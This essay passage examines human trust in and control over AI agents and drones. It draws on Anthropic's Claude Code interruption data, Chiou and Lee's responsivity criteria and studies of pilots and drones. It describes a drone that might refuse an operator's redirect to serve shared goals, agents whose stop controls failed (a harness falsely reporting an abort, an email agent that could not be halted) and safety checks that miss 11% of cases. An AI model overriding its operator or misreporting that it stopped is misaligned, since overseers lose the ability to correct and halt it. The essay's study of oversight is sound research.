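The two increases are compatible. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens and have little need to interrupt, while users who have turned on automatic approval have to stop the agent while it is working. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, instead of checking every step.

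Anthropic also used its own AI model, Claude, to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

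Users interrupted far more often because they had information the agent lacked or had noticed a mistake than because they had changed their minds about the goal. The ability to redirect the agent is most valuable in the first two cases.

These records describe behaviour, and Anthropic did not ask users how much they trusted the agent. A person may turn on automatic approval because they trust the agent or because they are tired of approving each action. New users also began with approval required, so part of the increase may come from people gradually finding the setting. Those who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction.

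The data come from one company and mostly concern software, which people can test before releasing it. Checking an agent's legal or medical work can take as much expertise as doing it, so users in those fields may hand over control more slowly. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff, however, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is per session, so it doesn't contradict the rise per turn among customers, but it suggests that a more capable agent may need less redirection.

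The February figures also predate a change in the default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, would replace step-by-step approval as the default on most plans. A high rate of automatic approval is therefore now weaker evidence of what users have chosen.

Users in these records gave up approving each action, but all of them could still interrupt the agent, which may be why so many felt comfortable with that change. To test this, Anthropic would have to remove the interrupt control from some users.

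### Responding to what the operator wants

Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, suggest looking beyond how much control a person has. (This is Jessica Lee, not the co-author of Lee and See's work on trust.) They observe that most researchers studying trust in automation assume a person is supervising a capable machine, and try to give that person the right information at the right time. Better information helps, but in complicated work people will always have to make decisions without some of the information they need. Too much information can also tire them and lead them to hand the decision to the machine.

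Complete control is also impossible in such settings, according to Chiou and Lee. They argue that trust over the long run depends on responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive machine adjusts to a person's aims, intentions and reasons as the work goes on. They propose five criteria, which might apply to the survey drone like this:

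| Criterion | What it could mean for the survey drone |
|---|---|
| Ability | The drone has enough battery and sensor range for the task, and alerts the operator early if it doesn't |
| Human-centred | The drone repeats the helicopter alert if the operator appears to have missed it |
| Collaboration | The operator always knows whether they or the software are choosing the route |
| Contextualisation | The route planner takes account of newly closed airspace |
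| Prioritisation | The drone puts the rescue ahead of the survey |

The last criterion can conflict with redirectability. Chiou and Lee want a machine to put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the wishes of the person working with it. If the operator ordered one more pass over the roof where the helicopter was about to arrive, a responsive drone might refuse. The helicopter crew would benefit, but the operator would lose the power to redirect the drone. Whether the operator still trusts the drone will probably depend on whether they agree with the goal and whether the drone judged the situation correctly.

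The theory could reconcile the experiments. Pan and colleagues' robot helped people do what they were trying to do, so they lost nothing by having less control. The Bristol robots ignored calls for help, so people had reason to trust them less. But a broad theory is easy to fit to results that are already known. To test theirs, Chiou and Lee would need to predict, before an experiment, which of two equally capable machines people will trust more.

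The research team drew up the criteria from 15 problems its members knew about, then searched for supporting research and selected 315 of 2,981 papers for full review. The team plans to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and test it with people. The test should check whether responsive machines also deserve more trust, because a drone could acknowledge every order promptly and still misjudge its distance from a helicopter.

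In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a speaker named Jbeily points to the debriefings where pilots can ask one another why they acted as they did, and wonders how to build that kind of trust with a drone. Debriefings let pilots find out how a human wingman responds to their aims. For a drone, a record of the options it considered would help, but only if the record accurately shows how the software chose.

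### When a loss of control should matter most

Five conditions seem likely to affect whether losing control lowers trust. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that less control means less trust.

| Condition | Why trust might fall | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is unexpected | The operator made plans that depended on having control | Untested: no comparison of expected and unexpected losses |
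| The machine makes a visible mistake | The operator sees the problem but cannot correct it | Partly tested: seeing mistakes reduces reliance on forecasts |
| The harm is irreversible | The operator cannot repair the damage later | Untested: participants risked only points or small payments |
| The operator knows something the machine doesn't | The operator cannot pass on the information | Untested for trust, but a common reason for interrupting Claude Code |
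| The fallback is unclear | The operator cannot tell what the machine will do next | Untested: no comparison of known and unknown fallbacks |

Among the influences on trust, visible mistakes have the most evidence, but it comes mainly from studies of people choosing whether to use a forecast. A mistake may do less damage to trust than designers fear. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered the pilots' opinion of the other drones. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that others need to repeat the study. This evidence doesn't show how pilots would react if a drone made a mistake just after they had lost the power to correct it.

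The operator's extra knowledge may matter more. In the Delft game, the agent entered rooms without information about which ones the player preferred, and a message could supply it. In the arm-guiding task, the robot already had the right path, so the person had nothing to add. Dietvorst and colleagues also expected their results to change if forecasters had important information that the model lacked, because larger adjustments might then improve accuracy. An operator who has just heard about a helicopter over the radio has such information. If the link then fails, the drone will fly on without it.

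Irreversible harm is harder to study because researchers can't put people in real danger. Field records don't provide enough evidence either. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible.

Testing every combination of the five conditions would take 32 (2^5) versions of an experiment, or 640 people at 20 per version. Starting with the loss of control alone would be more practical. Everyone could supervise the same simulated survey drone, and some participants would lose the ability to redirect it halfway through. The drone would fly equally well in every version. The researchers would measure trust by asking about it before and after, then measure reliance by offering everyone a paid choice between sending the same drone out again and doing the next survey by hand.

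If trust fell even though the drone flew just as well, losing control would be the likely cause. The researchers could then add one condition at a time, such as warning half the participants that the link would fail or showing half of them the drone's return route.

### Trusting a control that does not work

Dietvorst and colleagues' results on small adjustments give some cause for worry. If a 2-percentile adjustment attracts almost as many people as a 10-percentile one, people may respond to having a control without paying much attention to what it can do. The researchers never gave anyone a fake control, and their weak one helped somewhat by persuading people to use a model that was better than their own judgement. But a weak control over a drone near a crowd could persuade an operator to take a risk they would otherwise refuse.

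Suppose operators need to recall a drone once in every 1,000 flights and believe the recall button works 99% of the time. They expect one failed recall in 100,000 flights. If the button works only 80% of the time, they will have one in 5,000, or 20 times as many. If their confidence in the button also leads them to fly over crowds five times as often, they will have 100 times as many failed recalls over crowds as they would have expected without the extra flights.

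This can happen with software too. Joshi's harness reported that it had aborted a command that was still running, and Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone. Both thought their stop controls worked until they needed or tested them.

Step-by-step approval can create the same false confidence, because users appear to have complete control even if they have started clicking yes by habit. The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour. Anthropic reported that its automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its tests, but the company was testing its own product, and Willison points out that 11% of cases would still get past the check. Users who stop paying attention because the check is there would again be trusting a safeguard too much.

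If nobody uses a control, its failure can also go unnoticed. *Steering While It Speaks* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a four-week study whose only participant, Ouilhet Olmos, hardly used the controls for redirecting a spoken briefing after the first week, although they had worked every time. Months without a stop order may mean that the machine is behaving well, that the operator has stopped watching, or that the button is awkward to reach. The record looks the same in each case and does not show whether the button still works.

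Operators can avoid relying on a broken control by practising with it. A survey team could order its drone to hold position at a safe moment in every flight, then check that it did. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that a control works at least 99% of the time, because a control that works 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99 to the 300th power). The tests also need to cover the conditions in which the team would use the control, because 300 successes beside the van are weak evidence that an order will get through when the drone is behind a ridge.

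A failed test should change how the team uses the drone, as well as how they feel about it. Until they fix the fault, they could fly it only where it would be safe even if no one could recall it.
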